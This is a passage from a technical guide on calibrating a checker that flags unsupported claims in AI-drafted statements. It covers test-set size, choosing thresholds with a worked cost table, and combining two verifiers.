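The test set must be large enough to measure a low false-alarm rate. If the check raises no false alarms on 30 supported claims, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% requires about 150 supported claims without a false alarm. Ten claims from each of 15 accounts are better than 150 from one long interview, because claims from the same account tend to trigger false alarms for the same reason.

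A paired test set contains far more unsupported claims than real drafts do, so the share of flags that are correct will be higher on the test set than on real drafts. The builder can correct for this by applying the test's miss and false-alarm rates to the proportion of claims that are unsupported in real drafts. Labelling 20 or 30 real drafts by hand will give a rough estimate of that proportion.

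### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss costs *k* times as much, the expected cost of checking a draft is:

cost = *k* × *u*(1 − *C*) + *sF*

The unit is the cost of one false alarm, perhaps a minute of the reviewer's time. The next table uses invented error rates for three thresholds and the same draft of 36 supported and 4 unsupported claims:

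| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if *k* = 3 | Cost if *k* = 10 | Cost if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 2% | **5.5** | 16.7 | 32.7 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 6.0 | **11.6** | 19.6 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 30% | 12.0 | 14.8 | **18.8** |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. A caseworker who will go through the draft line by line with the declarant might choose *k* = 3, because someone will probably notice a missed word anyway. For a witness statement in a criminal trial, even *k* = 20 may be too low. The formula gives every false alarm equal weight, but a tired reviewer may start dismissing flags without reading them, so there is reason to be cautious about the highest threshold even where it has the lowest value.

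Maximising balanced accuracy is a poor substitute for this calculation. Godbole and Jia tried it on four sets of AI-written answers, using labelled examples from one AI system to set the threshold for the others. Each time, the verifier's estimate of how many claims were unsupported became less accurate than at the default threshold. On news summaries, the average error rose from 3.9 to 14.8 percentage points. Choosing the threshold that gave the right number of flags on the labelled examples reduced the error to 1.9 points. This keeps the reviewer's list to a sensible length, although the flags may still be on the wrong claims.

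The builder can also set a separate threshold for each type of addition. A stricter threshold for motives and legal labels will catch more of the serious errors without flagging more reworded dates. The builder should keep both versions of a pair together when splitting the accounts into one set for choosing thresholds and another for measuring error rates.

Adding a second verifier can reduce either false alarms or missed claims, but at the expense of the other. Suppose two verifiers each catch 80% of unsupported claims, wrongly flag 10% of supported ones, and make their errors independently. If the check shows only claims that both flag, the false alarm rate falls to 1%, but the catch rate falls to 64%. If it shows claims that either flags, the catch rate rises to 96% and the false alarm rate to 19%. Real verifiers make some of the same errors, so the actual changes will be smaller. For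 a signed statement, the check can show every claim that either verifier flags, with those that both flagged at the top.
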